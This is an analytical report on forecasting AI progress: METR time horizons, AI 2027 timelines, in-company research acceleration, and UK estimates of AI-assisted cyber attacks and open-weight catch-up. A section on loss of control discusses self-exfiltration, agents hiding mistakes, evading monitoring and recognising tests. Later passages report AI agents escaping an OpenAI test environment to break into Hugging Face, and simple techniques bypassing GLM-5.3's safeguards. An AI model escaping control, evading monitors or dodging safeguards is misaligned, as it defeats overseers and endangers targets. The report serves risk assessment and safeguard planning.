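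| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

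The formula treats every doubling as equally hard, which is not quite true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 may have come from models passing through this easier range. However, the best models were past it by early 2025, and the horizon still doubled in less than four months on average between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5.

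On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used this trend to predict that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The older trend pointed to just under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the estimate because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By that measure, more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year had already happened. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) calls the forecast much too conservative, but doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the uncertainty interval is so wide that Opus 4.6 might have been no better than its predecessor or might already have been far beyond the forecast.

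### Why the newest estimates are the least certain

METR has few tasks that are hard enough to test the best models. The January update more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, but only to 31, and METR had timed people on five of them. Researchers estimated the length of the other 26. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so a forecast for month-long projects extends the curve well beyond anything METR has tested.

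There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. In its March analysis, METR found that excluding publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the difference came from a few AI research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. When the researcher counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better performance should not lower the estimate, but it made the fitted curve steeper, so the curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double the 80% horizons.

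Measurements of how long the tasks take humans are also noisy. About 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, though the researcher could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

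Estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human completion times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope. At a four-month doubling time, changing the starting point by a factor of 2.3 moves the forecast date by about five months. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical expert.

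In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The longest 80% horizon it had measured by then was 3.1 hours. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

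The models did much worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but this is harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. An automated researcher would have to do both kinds of work, and the classic time horizon gives little evidence of how well a model would do the second.

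### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, has made the best-known forecasts based on METR's trend. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicts AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

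The project now forecasts three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task.

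The AI Futures Model, which succeeded the one behind *AI 2027*, estimates how much "effective compute" each milestone requires. Effective compute is the computation that goes into an AI model, adjusted for improvements in methods. The original version of the AI Futures Model estimates the amount needed for an Automated Coder by extending METR's trend until the horizon is long enough. It also assumes that AI speeds up research as it improves, so effective compute grows faster and the next improvement comes sooner.

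The time horizon may also grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. One argument for this is that someone who can manage a month-long project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. Another is that an AI better than people at tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite.

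The forecast depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate that an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Reaching that from Opus 4.6's 1.2 hours takes 10.7 doublings. At a constant four months per doubling, the horizon would reach one year after 43 months, in September 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, it would do so after 27 months, in May 2028. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder, from the more elaborate model, was mid-2028.

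Such a curve also makes the forecast less sensitive to the measured starting horizon. If that horizon were ten times shorter, a constant doubling time would delay the result by 13 months, but the accelerating curve would delay it by only four. The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 40 months, whatever horizon it started from. In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal made this insensitivity a central objection to the model behind *AI 2027*. A forecast that depends so little on what models can do today depends mostly on the assumption that doublings get faster.

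METR's early data gave that assumption little support. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that runs to infinity on a fixed date. The faster growth since then could be the start of an accelerating curve, or a one-time increase in the growth rate that came with reasoning models. A few more years of data would help distinguish them, but AI research may be automated before then.

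The project has since conceded much of the criticism. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that basing the forecast on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and disagreements about faster-than-exponential growth lead to vastly different predictions.

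They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, that quantity is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, and engineers are three times as fast. Uplift is closer to what the forecasters care about, but the data are largely self-reported by engineers.

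### The project's record and latest dates

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July, with more data, they raised the 65% estimate to about 75%. The scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, and from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%.

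Few forecasters publish such a check on their own work. These predictions were too fast, whereas most forecasts of test scores were too slow. But the 65% depends on how the authors combined the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, with a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse measure. The grading covers only the early part of the scenario, before AI was supposed to do most of the research, so it can't test the most important claim, that progress will then speed up enormously.

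The project's dates moved later after *AI 2027*, then earlier again:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | From automated coding to superintelligence (*AI 2027* scenario) | During 2027 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder (Kokotajlo's median) | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (Kokotajlo's median) | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (Kokotajlo) | 50% chance before 2029 |
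| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (all the authors) | Likely in 2027 |

Some of the change in April came from Kokotajlo, who was impressed by Opus 4.6 and lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

The change in November came mainly from a single report, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of that had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

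They then tried several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher:

- Keeping only the simulated futures in which AI has multiplied the pace by 1.7 gives a median of February 2027. Adding a condition that the figure was 1.2 in May makes it later.
- Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
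- Extending the gains in productivity that staff report gives mid-2028.

All the authors now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. (Anthropic has since delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks.)

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because they all rely heavily on recent data from the same few companies. The February 2027 date is especially fragile because it comes from the small fraction of simulations that matched a result to which the model gave a very low probability. A result that unlikely suggests that something in the model is wrong, but the paper reaches no strong conclusions about what.

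Outsiders also can't check the evidence behind the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around METR's estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. That range runs from AI being a useful tool for researchers to the company doing three years' work in one.

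### Measuring research inside the companies

OpenAI has published more detailed figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from 18 November, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by how long a person would need:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
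|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. The work is also expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

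These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If we draw a curve like METR's through both October figures, placing each at the middle of its time band, the success rate falls to 50% for tasks of about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. On these estimates, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work would have doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace but from a much lower level.

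At 80% success, however, the same two curves give horizons of about 13 minutes for March and 16 minutes for October, which is hardly any growth. These numbers are very approximate because each curve has only two points, but they are in line with the criticism by Naam, who puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at around 12 minutes and Google's at around 9.

Naam compares these with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on Epoch's capability index into time horizons, not from a METR measurement. When Naam matches the models more closely, the ratio for OpenAI falls to 33. Even METR's measured 3.1 hours from the spring is about 15 times OpenAI's figure, so the gap is large whichever comparison is right.

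Part of the gap is expected, because METR's tasks are unusually tidy and the people whose times served as the human baseline were new to them. An employee who knows the project would finish many tasks sooner, and an automated grader would not detect that code was unfit for use. In earlier work, METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of researchers' requests can't be done as stated, a model must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon could then stay short for years while models improved at every feasible task, which would make it a poor guide to how soon AI could take over most of the work.

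Naam's second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others. Nobody outside can tell, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

AI can speed up research a lot even if it fails at half of its tasks, because a person can start many agents at once, discard the bad results and step in where needed. In a small experiment reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using an AI model that METR assigned at random. Those with the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the task had a clear measure of success, and people still chose what to try. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that, on a broader range of real work at Epoch AI, none of six leading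 models met the standard for an employee.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will reach about 23 hours, or three working days, by then. It would not reach a working month until about May 2029. OpenAI could still meet its target if progress accelerates, or if it counts a system that does many three-day tasks under human direction as an automated researcher.

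### From task length to loss of control

A task-length trend is most useful for deciding when to start building a safeguard. Suppose a developer wants new monitoring before its models can do month-long projects, and the monitoring takes 12 months to build. If its best model has a 16-hour horizon, the developer has to start within about two months if the horizon doubles every four months, but has almost a year if it doubles every seven. Since nobody knows which rate will hold, and a late safeguard is worse than an early one, the developer has good reason to plan for a four-month doubling time.

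However, the 50% horizon may be the wrong threshold for this purpose. A manager can use it to judge when a model becomes useful, but for some kinds of loss of control, such as a model copying itself to a computer outside the company, one success might be enough. On METR's curve with β = 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 20% of tasks that take a month (167 hours). That figure is a guess, since METR has no tasks of that length. If it is right, a developer that waits for the horizon to reach 167 hours would be waiting for the success rate on these tasks to rise from 20% to 50%.

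An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a month-long project in about 33 hours, so a supervisor who reviews its work once a week would see the project only after it was complete.

The trend also doesn't show whether a model would try to escape control. METR's tasks measure whether an agent can do what someone asked, and an agent that hides its mistakes or evades monitoring might have a much shorter horizon than one that stops when told to. Estimating that risk requires separate tests of how models behave, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

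When a company could lose control also depends on what it lets its agents do. One developer could let them change training code and start large runs by themselves, while another with the same model requires a person to approve each step. The first could lose control years before the second, even though the time horizon is identical. As research speeds up, human approval becomes the slowest part of the process, and a company that fears its rivals may drop it before its models are reliable enough to work alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

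## Cyber attacks: Britain's estimates of how fast AI is improving

Two British government bodies estimate the danger of AI-assisted hacking. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes written judgements of how AI will change the threat over the next two years or so. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, measures the length of the hacking tasks they can complete and how quickly that length is growing. The NCSC's judgements come close to forecasting harm but aren't quantified, and AISI's figures cover only what models can do in tests. SaferAI, a nonprofit, has tried to connect the two kinds of estimate by asking experts how much damage they would expect from a model with a given test score.

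### Forecasts in words

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, looked ahead to 2025. Its successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed in May 2025. For both, analysts combined classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and public sources. They considered attackers' motives, skills and money, and how fast defenders fix known flaws, so both assessments take much more account of deployment context than a trend of test scores does. But outsiders can't see the classified intelligence, so they can't check much of the reasoning.

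The analysts express probabilities in seven standard terms. The UK government's guidance, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), gives the range for each term. It explains that exact percentages would look too precise, because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. The table matches the terms with judgements from the NCSC's 2025 assessment.

| Term | Probability | Judgement about the period to 2027 |
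|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | (none) |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Likely | 55–75% | A technical development comes as a surprise |
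| Highly likely | 80–90% | More states and other groups gain AI tools for breaking into systems |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI makes intrusions more effective, so they become more frequent and intense |

Five of the six key judgements in that assessment contain "almost certainly". They are safe forecasts, partly because they don't give amounts. The last row of the table would be right whether attacks rose by 1% or by 500%, but a hospital deciding how much to spend on security would want to know how large a rise to expect.

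The 2024 assessment was more specific, estimating how much AI would help attackers at three skill levels with each of five stages of an attack. Novices would gain most in social engineering (tricking people into giving access), though from a low base. AI would not help them move through a network once inside, and would help skilled attackers do so very little. The assessment judged more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. These forecasts assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which the NCSC defined only loosely. Reasoning models arrived later in 2024, and it is unclear whether they would count as such a breakthrough.

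### Checking the judgements against events

Britain's NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year covered by its 2025 review, up from 89 the year before, according to CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week*. Eighteen of them, nearly 50% more than the year before, were "highly significant", meaning that they could have seriously disrupted essential services.

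It is much less clear that AI was responsible. The NCSC suggested in January 2024 that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. That is a poor test, because attacks also increase for other reasons. The 2025 rise in highly significant incidents was the third in a row, so the growth began before AI could have given attackers much help. In its annual review for 2024, the NCSC stated that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks, but this is weak confirmation because the NCSC was judging its own forecast.

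Developers' records are better evidence that attackers use AI, though not of how much damage results. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample covers one company's service and includes only cases with enough detail to study. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. That count covers different targets from the earlier figure of 204, so the two don't form a trend.

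The judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" now looks doubtful. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy with a commercial interest in cyber defence, lists three cases. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August, suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country.

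None of the three clearly settles the question. Booz Allen says people still step in at critical decision points during such operations, which fits the NCSC's view that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. No human attacker directed the Hugging Face intrusion, but it began as a test and its aim was not espionage or extortion. If the intrusion counts, a 30% forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49, but one miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, especially as the NCSC had warned that a technical surprise was likely.

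The NCSC's 2024 judgement about novices has held up less well. It expected AI to help them mainly to gain access and gather information in the period to 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that people without expertise could now solve hacking challenges that they could not solve in 2025. The NCSC's judgement may therefore have been right for the period it covered and out of date soon afterwards.

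### AISI's doubling time

AISI applies METR's time-horizon method to its "narrow cyber suite", a set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target system. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It usually reports the 80% horizon, and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the result was 16 minutes.

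In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, for the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend implied, as AISI reported in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The first revision alone moves a forecast date by almost a year. Going from 16 minutes to about two hours takes three doublings:

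3 × 8 months = 24 months

3 × 4.7 months ≈ 14 months

Counting from September 2025, the two-hour horizon would arrive in September 2027 on the November estimate and around the end of November 2026 on the February estimate. If hospitals need 18 months to replace their most vulnerable systems, they could have waited six months before starting on the November estimate, but on the February estimate they were already four months late in September 2025, before either estimate was published.

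By April 2026, Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at the six AISI tasks that take experts eight hours or more. If that means its 80% horizon was at least eight hours, the horizon had doubled nearly five times in seven months, rather than the one and a half times implied by the February estimate. This is a rough figure based on six tasks, and AISI had timed people on few of them. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can't tell from this suite where the model would start to fail. AISI did not know whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

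AISI tested its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range shows that the fit to past models was stable, but it is not a forecast interval. AISI calls its curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law" and adds that the evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Planners still have to assume some rate of progress, and these measurements are among the best available. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, about 4.2 months, from METR's software tasks.

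The length of the horizon also depends on which humans the models are compared with. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, estimated that the best models had a 50% horizon of only about six minutes on hacking tasks. Many of the human times came from competitions, where the recorded time is the fastest team's. A task that a champion team solves in six minutes might take an ordinary professional an hour. Peters accepts that this could explain much of the gap with METR's far longer horizons for software.

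### How the token budget changes the answer

Lyptus Research's 2026 study used ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. It puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million.

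The horizon therefore grew 3.4-fold, or about 1.8 doublings, without any change to the model. At 5.7 months per doubling, the larger budget had the same effect as ten months of progress. Part of the gain may come from second attempts, because the researchers reran only the tasks that the model had failed.

A difference like this can decide whether a model has crossed into a risk tier. METR's template for the EU Code proposes a cyber tier at a 50% horizon of eight hours. GPT-5.3 Codex would be well below that tier with a budget of two million tokens and above it with ten million. If a developer defines the tier without a token budget, its forecast date is uncertain by most of a year.

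AISI and the security company Irregular found the same effect in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Even then, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If a model succeeds in 5% of $10 attempts, each success costs $200 on average, which a criminal group could easily afford. A low success rate in a test report may therefore still matter a lot when failed attempts cost so little and go unnoticed.

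AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens because without it the newest models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated, and because it makes old and new models comparable. But newer models make better use of large numbers of tokens than older ones did, so a trend measured under a fixed limit probably understates how fast the danger is growing, as well as how large it already is. This effect may be specific to hacking, since METR's results suggest that extra tokens don't help as much with every software task.

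### Scores on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to attack. In the first two ranges, the model starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders. The table gives results from May and December 2026.

| Range | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network, 32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
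| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system, 7 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy (more secure network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | no attempts |
| | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run |

Extending the earlier scores on The Last Ones would have given a forecast that was years too late. AISI found that the average number of steps completed with ten million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. At that pace, a model would complete all 32 steps in about 2030, but an earlier version of Mythos Preview did so in April 2026.

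Larger token budgets explain some of the difference, as AISI has used up to 100 million tokens on the ranges. The rest is mostly because small improvements per step compound over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an average of 9.8 completed steps would mean that the model got each step right about 91% of the time and finished the whole attack in about 5% of attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 98.4% would raise the completion rate to 60%. The average number of steps completed is therefore a poor guide to how close a model is to finishing.

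Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger security controls and no way in planted by its designers. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, AISI describes the two models' success as a rapid advance since April. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users could not expect the same help. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised reassessing risks, exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. A measurement rather than a forecast prompted this warning, so organisations that need a year to improve their defences received it after the models already existed.

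### Turning a score into an estimate of harm

None of these measurements gives the damage that attackers would do with such a model. SaferAI's approach is to divide an attack into factors, ask experts how a given test result would change each one, and multiply:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) links AI performance on a hacking test to the chance of success at one step of a cyber attack. In its scenario, a criminal group attacks a large American company, and the step is creating and deploying working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of doing this without AI at 25%. The researchers then chose five tasks from the Cybench hacking test. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes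 for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve.

The experts put the chance at 30 to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40 to 65% with a model that could solve everything in the test. If nothing else changes, expected harm rises by 20 to 40% in the first case and by 60 to 160% in the second.

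The researchers had split the experts into two groups, and that last range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. One group thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them greatly. The other thought that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to handle many connected problems at once. Both groups had seen the same scores, and more scores of the same kind would not have resolved their disagreement. The sample was also tiny, with only seven experts answering every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded answers from two who had misunderstood the question.

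SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, the researchers first used data on past incidents to estimate the risk without AI. They then linked each factor to Cybench or to BountyBench, a test based on 40 real software flaws, and collected estimates for five levels of difficulty. Finally, a computer drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

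This takes a lot of expert time. The scenario of ransomware against small companies has ten factors, so each expert had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The researchers approached 43 experts and nine agreed. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts.

The AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected losses fell below the level without AI, for two reasons. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than those in the original data, a flaw in the method that lowered the average by removing rare, very expensive attacks.

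Where humans and simulated experts judged the same scenario, their estimates of individual success rates differed by only 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, for which the simulated figures were up to 70% lower. These differences grow when the estimates are multiplied together, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated one. Some human answers were careless: one expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

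Other steps in the method are weak for lack of data. The biggest increase in risk from the AI of autumn 2025 was in phishing, but neither test measures the ability to deceive people, so the experts had to infer it from performance on technical puzzles. The figures for risk without AI are uncertain because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. The tests are also becoming too easy. The study took a Cybench score of 55% as the state of the art, but the best score had reached 82% by the end of 2025. Once models solve every task, the method can't distinguish a model that can barely solve them all from a much more dangerous one.

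Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and do not present their results as a forecast. They hope experts will use the models to find out where they disagree with each other. The size of the gap between human and simulated estimates is a reason for governments not to set risk tiers in expected dollars of damage yet. Comparisons within one scenario, such as which stage of an attack AI helps with most, are safer because errors in the starting figures affect them less.

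The calculations also assume that attackers can use a model's full capabilities without being blocked by safeguards. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that many attackers avoided the best models because the companies running them could watch what they did. If so, real damage could stay well below such estimates as long as attackers have to use a model on its developer's computers.

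## How long until rivals and open-weight models catch up

A developer can monitor its users, refuse dangerous requests and ban people who make them, but this doesn't protect the public from someone who uses an equally capable model elsewhere. A hospital is in more danger once criminals can privately run a model that can break into its network than when only one careful company has such a model. When people gain wide access to a dangerous capability therefore matters as much as when the first model crosses the threshold, and the date of wide access depends on how quickly other developers catch up.

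Open-weight models matter most here because their release is irreversible. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer can't monitor, update or withdraw copies running on other people's computers, and that users can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Some models rarely refuse such requests in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks SaferAI gave it.

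### Anthropic's forecast for Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) from start to finish by itself. Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and offered it for defensive use through Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Only around 40 organisations had access, including Glasswing's 12 members, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Anthropic estimated that another company would release a model with similar hacking ability in six to 18 months, between October 2026 and October 2027.

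AISI found a model comparable to Mythos Preview within a month. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in two of ten attempts, while Mythos Preview completed it in three. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking challenges.

Ten attempts per model are too few to distinguish two success rates this close. The newer Mythos Preview led by six to three in AISI's later tests, but it would have a lead at least that large about 18% of the time even if the two models were equally good. It also completed the industrial network first, so it probably was somewhat better at long attacks. However, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest self-contained tasks on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted its token limit. "Similar" seems a fair description of the two models.

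Anthropic's estimate was therefore at least five months too late as a forecast of when a second company would have the capability. OpenAI must already have been developing GPT-5.5 when Anthropic made the estimate, but outsiders could see only the models OpenAI had released. Anyone who judges rivals by their public models will tend to underestimate them.

However, OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders. Criminals could not freely use either company's model for hacking, so defenders kept some of their head start.

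They lost most of the rest when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. A month after the weights came out, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models like Mythos "have now arrived". In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but it was also conceding that its own lead had ended early. If GLM-5.3 is similar enough to Mythos Preview, wide access came less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, over a month before the earliest date in the forecast.

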